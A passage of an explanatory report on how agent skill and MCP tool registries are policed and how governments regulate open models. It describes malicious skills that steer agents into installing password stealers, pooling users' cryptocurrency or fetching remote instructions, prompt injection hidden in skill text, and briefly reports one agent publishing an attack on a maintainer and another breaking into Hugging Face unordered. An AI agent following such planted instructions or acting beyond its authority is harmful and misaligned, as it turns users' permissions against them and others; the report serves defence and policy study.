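Casper and colleagues also discuss proof of training, a cryptographic record that would let a developer show, for example, that it had left certain data out. This would make claims about filtering easier to trust, but producing such a proof for a leading model currently takes far too much computing power. The proof would also cover only the developer's own training, so someone who downloaded the model could still fine-tune it on the excluded data.

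## How are registries of agent skills and tools policed?

Besides fine-tuning a downloaded model, people can change what it does by adding skills to an agent it runs. A skill is a page of instructions that gives the agent new abilities, and anyone can write and share one. Attackers began using open skill registries almost as soon as the registries became popular.

### What a skill is made of

A skill is mainly a text file that explains how to do a task and when the skill applies. The author can add scripts, reference documents and a list of the access the skill needs. When an agent decides that a skill suits its task, it loads the full text and follows it, which may mean running commands, reading files or sending messages.

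Only about 10% of the 67,453 skills covered in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) included code files, so a malware scanner has little to examine in the rest.

A skill's text is also hard to judge on its own. An instruction to send a summary of the user's email to an outside address is useful if the address belongs to the user, but theft if it is the skill author's. One scanner flagged possible data theft in 1,196 skills that the registry rated clean and 996 that it rated suspicious. Models may also interpret the same sentence differently, so a test with one model doesn't show what another would do.

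A malicious skill can do a lot of damage because the agent follows its instructions with the user's permissions. Ian Ahl, a security researcher quoted by The Hacker News, says that a bad browser extension compromises one system, while a bad skill may compromise every system the agent has a password for.

### ClawHub's first weeks

OpenClaw, the free software behind the agent that attacked Matplotlib's maintainer, grew fast. NVIDIA's *What OpenClaw Agents Mean for Every Organization* reports that the project passed 100,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, in January 2026 and 250,000 by March, more than any other software project had. OpenClaw's skill registry, ClawHub, had hosted 3,984 skills by February 3 and offered more than 67,000 at the end of May.

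At first, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish skills on ClawHub. Between January 27 and February 1, attackers uploaded over 230 harmful skills to ClawHub and GitHub, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). The skills imitated cryptocurrency trading systems and social media tools, and their instructions tricked people into installing password-stealing malware. The developers said they could not review so many submissions.

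Several groups then tried to count the malicious skills. SC Media reports an audit by the security company Koi Security, which named the main campaign ClawHavoc. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* gives a much larger total for the campaign, while the academic audit *ClawdPwned* gives a much smaller one for the registry. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Snyk, counts only skills that a person confirmed as malicious. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) counts skills that were insecure but not malicious.

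| Count by | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | Malicious, among 2,857 skills | 341 (12%) |
| Antiy | Malicious packages in the ClawHavoc campaign | 1,184 |
| *ClawdPwned* | Likely malicious, among 2,556 skills | 49 (2%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Confirmed malicious, among 3,984 skills | 76 (2%) |
| Snyk | Insecure, among the same 3,984 skills | 283 (7%) |

The counts of malicious code differ partly because the researchers searched at different times and required different amounts of proof. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged, so their count of 76 is a minimum.

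A few publishers were responsible for most of the malicious skills. Koi Security linked 335 of the 341 it found to one campaign. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* attributes Antiy's total to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677 packages. Limiting how many skills a new account could publish would probably have stopped more of them than a better scanner.

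The 283 insecure skills work as described, but they instruct the agent to handle secrets carelessly. One shopping skill has the agent collect the user's card number and security code and put them into a command, so both pass through the AI company's servers and remain in the agent's records. Snyk describes such skills as "not active malware", but later on the same page it tells readers to uninstall "these malicious agent skills". A registry that also confused insecure skills with malicious ones might ban an honest author who only needed to correct a few lines.

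### The agreement with VirusTotal

In February OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, would check every skill on ClawHub. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs the skill's files into one archive and calculates its hash. If VirusTotal has already analysed an identical archive, ClawHub uses that verdict. Otherwise it uploads the archive, and Google's Gemini model reads the instructions and any scripts and describes what the skill would actually do.

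ClawHub automatically approves skills judged harmless in a scan, puts a warning on suspicious ones but leaves them available, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily in case a harmless one has become malicious.

OpenClaw said this was "not a silver bullet". A harmful request in ordinary language doesn't match any known virus, and a carefully written prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions) won't appear in a threat database. Gemini might still detect either, since it reads the text.

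The daily rescans are also limited because they cover only the files on ClawHub. About 3% of the skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined depended on outside material that could change the agent's behaviour later. For example, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a skill that regularly fetched new instructions from its website. Whoever ran the site could have redirected all of its 1.5 million users' agents without changing anything on ClawHub.

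### What still got through

Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research group, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five harmful skills that the checks had not blocked. Three delivered programs that steal passwords from Macs. Another gave financial advice that always led to links that earned its publisher a commission. The last had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, as part of a scheme to create false demand for a new digital token. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned their publishers' accounts.

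Five cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills. But another security company, JFrog, had publicly described one of the five in March, and people could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub could have removed that one without a better scanner if someone there had read JFrog's report and acted on it. PyPI's administrators usually act on such reports within a day.

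The financial skills are harder for a malware scanner to recognise because they don't have to break into anything. The agent makes a recommendation or a payment, which is what its user installed it to do.

### Three scanners and an AI judge

On June 1 OpenClaw announced a stricter process for checking skills with the chip maker NVIDIA. OpenClaw says every new version of a skill now goes through three scanners before publication. VirusTotal looks for known malware, a second scanner looks for dangerous patterns in the code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for hidden instructions, excessive access and differences between a skill's stated and actual behavior. An AI reviewer called ClawScan then uses the results and the publisher's history to classify the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. Each skill also gets a Skill Card, which records who published it, where it came from and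 what it can do.

The scanners rarely agreed. At least one flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but 82% of those were flagged by only one, and all three flagged just 468. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan called malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. OpenClaw takes this as evidence that the tools detect different risks. However, the 192 skills that SkillSpector didn't flag had no result from it at all, so the comparison doesn't show that it is bad at finding malware.

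ClawScan classified 61.9% of the skills as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% as malicious. An OpenAI model produced nearly all of these classifications, and Koc and colleagues have not yet published human judgements to compare them with, so the 0.3% is a poor estimate of how many skills are actually malicious.

A warning on more than a third of the registry is also likely to lose its effect, like the "caution" label on Hugging Face's pickle files. One suspicious skill came from a well-known OpenClaw maintainer. It controls Roku television devices as promised, but the maintainer had not properly disclosed that it could also take commands through Telegram.

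ClawHub now gives each skill two separate ratings, which is more useful than a single rating. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that the risk level describes how much power a skill has, while the audit status indicates how the user should respond. For example, a skill that publishes blog posts can have considerable power and still do only what it claims to do.

ClawHub is stricter than GitHub about dual-use tools. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans tools for unauthorised access and for avoiding detection, but allows defensive security tools that leave decisions to a person. One of the 206 "malicious" skills helps agents get past websites' checks for bots. It may be safe for the person who installs it but unwelcome to others, so the label covers skills that help users harm others as well as skills that harm their users.

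Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, any logged-in user can report a skill, and staff can hide it during a review. Owners can see the scan results, correct the skill and upload a new version. People who lose their accounts can appeal.

### Copies outside ClawHub

ClawHub's checks don't cover skills on other sites. In November 2026 the security company AIR Security described fake "improved" versions of popular skills for coding agents that installed a password-stealing program on Windows. The original account was gone, but ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 487 public repositories, 413 of them forks, still carried the malicious files on November 26. One fake skill was still available on skills.sh, another skill directory, which showed it as having passed three security audits.

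A high download count doesn't show that a skill is safe, either. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned existing skills and added malicious code later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate these counts, but a high count can still persuade people to install a skill.

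OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) is now free software, so other registries and companies can run the same kind of checks themselves, and so can attackers.

### The Model Context Protocol registry

Agents also get new abilities through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers the agent a set of tools, such as one for searching a company's files, and describes each in ordinary language. The MCP project announced a preview of an official registry of public servers in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

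The official Model Context Protocol registry lists descriptions of servers and where to get them, but does not store their code. The *Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive". Its maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work at all. They don't promise to catch everything, and other registries that build on the list can set stricter rules.

Publishers must prove that they control the name they use, either by logging in to the matching GitHub account or by showing that they own the matching web domain. They must also prove that the package behind the server is theirs, and Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026) adds that the package must come from a permitted registry. These checks make it harder to pass off a fake server as a well-known company's. This kind of impersonation has been a problem on ClawHub, where Underhill's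 *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (2026) describes people taking names that users would associate with somebody else.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry relies on package registries such as npm to scan code, and on marketplaces that reuse its list to add their own checks or ratings. This avoids repeating npm's work, but may leave a risk specific to agents unchecked. A model may treat a tool's description as an instruction, and npm's malware scan is not designed to find harmful text there. Some servers also run on their publishers' own computers, where no registry can inspect the code.

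MCP now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation announced in December 2025. Anthropic, which created MCP, set up the foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block, and each contributed a project. The foundation's board decides how to spend members' money and which projects to admit, while MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions. The foundation's ownership of MCP prevents one AI company from owning a standard that its competitors depend on, but the foundation doesn't vet individual servers. It could pay for shared scanning, much as Alpha-Omega pays for PyPI's security engineer.

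OpenClaw has a separate foundation. Red Hat announced its support for the foundation in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*).

### Limiting the damage

Since some malicious skills will get past any screening, it matters what they can do once someone has installed them.

| Safeguard | What exists now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared permissions | ClawHub checks whether a skill's contents match its declaration | A declaration does not itself restrict the agent |
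| Sandbox | OpenClaw offers one, and NVIDIA has further controls | The agent still needs access to real accounts |
| Signed publishers | Proposed for ClawHub in May 2026; MCP checks names | A verified publisher can still share a bad skill |
| Installation delay | Common for packages; ClawHub's audit and moderation rules don't mention one | Someone must examine the skill during the wait |
| Remote disabling | ClawHub can block new downloads | Installed copies keep working |

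A sandbox is probably the most useful of these, because it works even if nobody has recognised the skill as malicious. In February, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found that OpenClaw's sandbox was off by default. Without it, the agent had access to the whole computer, and many security decisions depended on the model's judgement. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that the September version changed the security features, so the sandbox may no longer be off by default. NVIDIA offers companies a set of designs called NemoClaw, which keeps an agent's sensitive actions and data access within each company's own rules.

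A sandbox that protects the user's files can't protect an email account that the agent is supposed to use. For that, the agent needs narrower permissions, such as permission to draft a message but not send it. A travel skill might be allowed to search for flights but have to ask before paying. Each request for approval makes the agent less convenient, and a user who sees twenty a day may start approving everything.

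An installation delay would have helped against the cloned skills that later turned malicious, if somebody had noticed the change in time. It would not help against a skill that fetches its instructions from a website, because those instructions can change after the user has installed the skill.

Remote disabling, which web browsers can use against malicious extensions, would help people who had already installed a bad skill. If OpenClaw checked a list of banned skills before each use, ClawHub could stop a password-stealing skill within minutes of recognising it. As with models, remote disabling could also block skills that users want to keep, so they should be able to turn it off. VirusTotal (2026) describes two experimental add-ons that let agents look up its reputation data themselves, which could leave the choice with the user.

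### Who answers for the harm?

The cryptocurrency skill could have cost both its users and outsiders money. Strangers might have mistaken the agents' activity for real demand and bought the token, and the publisher could then have sold its holdings and left them with the losses. The publisher designed the scheme and is the obvious person to blame, but may be known only by the name of a banned account. The users gave their agents access to a wallet, ClawHub listed the skill, and OpenClaw's developers built an agent that would follow its instructions.

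Under OpenClaw's MIT licence, its authors are not liable for damage caused by the software. ClawHub says that a passed audit is no guarantee and that it doesn't maintain or repair other people's skills. These disclaimers are aimed at people who use the software. The people who bought the token never accepted them, so they don't settle what anyone owes those buyers.

It seems fairest to base responsibility on what each party could have controlled. The person running an agent decides which accounts it can reach and whether it can act without asking. The owner of the agent that attacked Matplotlib's maintainer in a post denied having read it before it appeared, but that is a poor defence because the owner had set up the agent to publish without supervision. A skill's author should answer for its instructions, including careless ones like those in the shopping skill.

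OpenClaw's developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose agent, but they chose to leave the sandbox off by default, so they have more responsibility for harm that a safer default would have prevented. The registry's responsibility grows once someone has warned it. ClawHub could reasonably have missed a new malicious skill on its first day, but leaving one up for two months after JFrog had publicly described it is much harder to excuse.

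The people most to blame may be the hardest to find, because a skill's publisher and an agent's owner can both remain anonymous. Victims may pursue the registry or the foundation instead, simply because it is identifiable and has sponsors. If ClawHub had to pay for the harm caused by every bad skill, it would probably have to stop accepting skills from strangers, because nobody can reliably vet 67,000 of them. It could afford to pay for harm from skills it left up after a credible warning.

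## What do governments require of open-source projects and hosts?

OpenClaw's licence disclaims its authors' liability for damage. A government can override such a disclaimer, and the European Union has partly done so. Its Cyber Resilience Act holds businesses responsible for the security of the software they supply, including any free components inside it, but requires much less of the people who wrote those components.

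### Manufacturers, stewards and volunteers

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers software and connected devices that businesses supply in Europe. A manufacturer must assess its product's risks and fix flaws for as long as it supports the product, normally at least five years. Fines for the worst violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of the manufacturer's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of these duties begin on December 11, 2027.

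Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a programmer who publishes a library and earns nothing from it isn't a manufacturer, and neither is someone who sends patches to another person's project. The act's introductory notes add that a site doesn't supply software commercially just by hosting it, so PyPI doesn't have to vouch for every package. The first draft was less clear, and in 2023 the Python Software Foundation warned that the foundation could become liable for companies' products just because they contained Python code.

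Foundations got their own category, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation that gives lasting support to particular open-source programs meant for commercial use and keeps them viable, but is not their manufacturer. The Apache Software Foundation seems to fit this description. A lone maintainer can't be a steward, because the category covers only legal persons such as companies and associations.

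A steward must write a security policy that encourages people to report flaws and helps developers deal with them and build secure software. The national authority that checks products can require the steward to hand over the policy and help reduce a risk. It can also order the steward to correct a failure, but it can't fine the steward.

The first reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Stewards have a narrower duty, which depends on how far they take part in development or whether an attack hits the development systems they provide. The article that extends reporting to stewards did not take effect early, so on a literal reading their duty starts in December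 2027.

The duty to report a flaw depends on the act's definition of active exploitation, which requires reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw on a system without the owner's permission. PHP2Shell, which became public less than six weeks after reporting began, might not meet that test, because the more than 50,000 attempts to exploit it have no known victim. The duty also means that government offices learn about flaws before they are fixed, although the office that receives a report can delay passing it on for security reasons.

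Under the act, manufacturers that find a flaw in an open-source component must tell whoever maintains it, and share the fix if they have written one. This could help maintainers who now get AI-written reports without patches. It could also bring them many requests from companies for security paperwork for their own files, though the act doesn't oblige volunteers to answer.

The foundations lobbied against the draft, then started preparing for the law. In April 2024 seven of them, including Apache, Eclipse, the Python Software Foundation and the PHP Foundation, announced that they would write common security specifications based on their projects' existing practices. The work continues in a group that Eclipse hosts. Shared specifications should save small foundations from each paying a lawyer to answer the same questions, though someone still has to keep the documents up to date.

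### Published code and American export law

American export law requires a licence to send certain technology abroad, and it used to treat encryption software much like a weapon. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that source code was speech and that the licensing system was unlawful. The court withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they decided it. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech covers source code.

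Published software now mostly falls outside export controls. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains that section 734.7 of the export regulations exempts widely distributed software, and links this exemption to free-speech values. Developers of some unusual encryption code still have to notify the government by email, but nearly everyone else on GitHub can publish a program without export paperwork. Sanctions are a separate body of law, and several Linux maintainers have lost their positions because of them.

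### Europe's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, sets lighter rules for developers who publish their models' weights. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They are exempt from this requirement if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and basic information about it. They must still have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

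The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes once a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. Anyone who publishes such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, just as the developer of a closed model must. Protecting the weights from theft serves no purpose once they are public, so the most useful of these duties is testing before release.

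The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open if it restricts companies with more than a set number of users, so the Llama licence's limit of 700 million monthly users would rule out the open-source exemption. Somebody who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning an image generator at home for 15 minutes uses far less than that.

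### The ban on nudification apps

An EU ban on AI apps that make fake nudes of people began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover practices the Act prohibits, so the ban applies to open-source apps too.

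The effect on shared model files is less certain. The act's prohibitions generally concern AI systems that someone puts on the market, puts into service or uses. A finished program like DeepNude is clearly a system, but a small file that lets an image generator reproduce one woman's face does nothing until somebody loads it into other software. The act also counts only commercial supply, whether paid or free, as putting a system on the market. A hobbyist who uploads such a file might argue that it is not a system and that sharing it is not commercial, and no court has yet had time to rule on either argument.

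Storing a nudification app doesn't make a host its maker, but under the EU's Digital Services Act a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up. Women who complained to Hugging Face about these tools used to rely mainly on the company's own policy. Women in Europe can now also cite a specific ban, and their complaints give the host knowledge that puts its protection at risk. Such complaints are likely to matter most for tools whose name or description states their purpose.

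### The American order and the Anthropic directive

The United States has no comparable law for open models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule didn't control open-weight models. An article in Tech Policy Press says this was because nobody could contain them after publication. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could therefore have avoided the requirement by publishing them. The government announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule.

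The Trump administration at first presented itself as a supporter of open models. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, contrasted its approach with the ban policymakers had been debating a year earlier.

Models that were good at hacking led the Trump administration to change its approach. On June 2, 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are strong enough to be "covered". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing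 in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for publishing a model.

The order also sets up a clearinghouse to check software flaws found by AI and coordinate repairs. This could help with maintainers' backlog. But the order names the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure as partners, and doesn't mention open-source projects, which would have to write many of the fixes.

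Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written evidence.

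The directive's legal basis was doubtful because both models stayed on Anthropic's servers, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that using a model from abroad is an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The department withdrew it on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*).

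Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that the promise not to require licences means little if officials can shut down a model after release whenever they get nervous. That seems right for closed models, but a similar order to an open-weight developer could have stopped further uploads without disabling the copies people had already downloaded.

### Are open models inside the voluntary framework?

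In July an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering it to. People who wanted more testing could cite the attack in support. Supporters of open models could point out that the agent came from a developer of closed models, and that Hugging Face turned to an open model after closed ones failed to help it analyse the attack. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that the US government finished its framework within weeks of such breaches.

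On August 4, officials described the framework to AI companies at the White House. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that it would exclude open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), it covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but open models could face review later if their abilities increased sharply.

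Nine days after the meeting, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its testing framework after all. It is hard to tell whether it did, because CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government still hadn't published the framework in September. The framework's threshold is classified, so developers who haven't seen the document can't plan a release around it.

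The arrangement may also be less voluntary than it sounds. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, quotes an analyst at Georgetown University who calls it soft compliance, because a company can hardly refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. In late June OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner individually. Five Democratic senators asked for clear public rules instead of changing instructions.

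### Chinese models, and China's own position

Many of the strongest open models come from China, where an American review has no legal force. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. The model was within one generation of the leading American ones. A 30-day review would have lasted longer than the 11 days between the announcement and the release.

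US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about Chinese developers copying American models, warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected the administration to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans can supply to them. A listing would not by itself make it illegal to download a company's model. The administration also drafted a measure aimed at Chinese open models, but shelved it.

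China's government promotes open models abroad while keeping the option of restricting them. An Atlantic Council article reports that Xi Jinping praised open-source AI in a speech on July 17 and presented China as a provider of public goods. A Chinese law professor quoted by the Jamestown Foundation expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too. But Uren reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions of its own, including on open weights, and the Jamestown Foundation sees signs of tiered rules. If both governments restricted their best models, developers elsewhere would have less to build on, though they would still have the models already published.

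### The July letter and the case for restriction

On July 24 a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter against restrictions. More than 270 organisations eventually signed it, including GitHub, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and OpenClaw. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find faults in an open model, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want the government to widen access to computing for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and base protections on demonstrated harms. Waiting for demonstrated harms suits software better than weights, because by the time there is evidence that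 criminals are using a published model, it is too late to take it away from them.

Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed that they hadn't. Anthropic never signed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company didn't want a ban on open weights. According to Gao, it does want compulsory testing, independent assessment and a government power to block dangerous releases. Masnick writes in his headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them [open-weight models] good".

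Masnick's charge is exaggerated, since most open models are too weak for such a test to stop them, but it is partly right about the strongest ones. A closed model can pass because of its safeguards, while a fair test of an open model has to assume that users will remove them. The same rule could therefore allow a closed model and block an equally capable open one. This would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also help a company that sells closed models. NVIDIA and Microsoft have a commercial interest in keeping open models available, because people who run free models need chips and servers.

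Some critics go further than Amodei. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes the fear of Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, that free models will destroy the investment needed to build better ones. It argues in reply that customers will keep paying for the leading models if they are worth the price. This is a good answer to the economic worry, but it doesn't address misuse.

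In a second Tech Policy Press article, MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but would put them through the government's review and outlaw those that fail. He rejects the argument that only criminals would then have the outlawed models, comparing it to an argument against gun control. Most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach the companies that provide these services.

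Others would rather wait before restricting open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that open weights won't last but says there is no need to spend political effort on banning them now, partly because closed models stay about six months ahead. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a British government estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, and wants the United States to develop safer open models itself. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that a software trade group urged lawmakers in December to protect access to open-weight models.

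### Could an American ban survive in court?

A ban on publishing model weights would probably face a free-speech challenge based on the encryption cases. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that those cases don't apply to weights, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights mostly instruct a machine. Another Lawfare article treats language models as pure speech because developers train them on speech. Rozenshtein's distinction fits the fact that nobody can read weights the way a reviewer reads a patch, but it fits less well when researchers publish weights so that others can check their work.

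In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. In older cases about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and it required prompt review by a judge. Similar rules would help a small developer, who can't wait a year for an answer. These rules would be hard to combine with a classified test, because a developer can't easily challenge a result it isn't allowed to see.

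The federal government faces legal obstacles besides free speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left it little room to regulate open-weight models. In 2024, for example, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. An agency that wanted to extend an export law to published weights would now have to convince a judge that Congress had allowed it, so a clear new statute would be safer.

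Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, places that many users have to pass through. Each possible chokepoint has its own gaps.

| Where the law acts | What it could require | Who could avoid it | Cost to volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
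| Developer | Tests or a licence before release | Foreign developers, and anyone with an older model | High for small laboratories, unless the rule exempts weaker models |
| Host | Removal of listed files, identity checks | People using foreign sites or private copies | Less anonymity, and mistaken removals |
| Cloud provider | Refusal to run listed models | People with their own hardware or a foreign provider | Low, except for those who rent computing |
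| User | Punishment for misuse | Anonymous or distant criminals | Almost none, unless possession is a crime |

Only a law that applies to developers can work before copies spread. Nearly all volunteers fall below the AI Act's computing threshold, because training a model above it takes a very large budget. But the threshold can miss a small model trained specifically for hacking. Testing what models can do would catch more of the models that warrant regulation, but someone would have to pay for the tests, and a non-profit laboratory can't afford them as easily as Google can.

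Governments can reach hosts more easily than thousands of uploaders, though removing files would probably stop mainly casual users, as Civitai's deletions did. A government could also send hosts the hashes of banned files, which even a small site could check easily, but only exact copies would match. Export licences are worse for hosts because they depend on who the user is. Just Security argues that such controls would force developers to check identities, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. Volunteers who share harmless fine-tuned models might then need export licences, and many would probably stop sharing.

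Cloud companies already know who pays them, so regulating them would burden fewer volunteers. It would most affect very large models that few people can run at home. The provider would still need a way to recognise a listed model without reading customers' private files, and a customer could try to avoid detection by renaming or slightly altering the model.

Laws against misuse place the smallest burden on open-source projects. In another Atlantic Council article, opponents of a ban on Chinese models describe the principle as regulating conduct rather than code. Trump takes this approach in one section of his order, which directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors can act without requiring anything of maintainers or hosts, but they usually do so only after a break-in and have to find the person responsible first.
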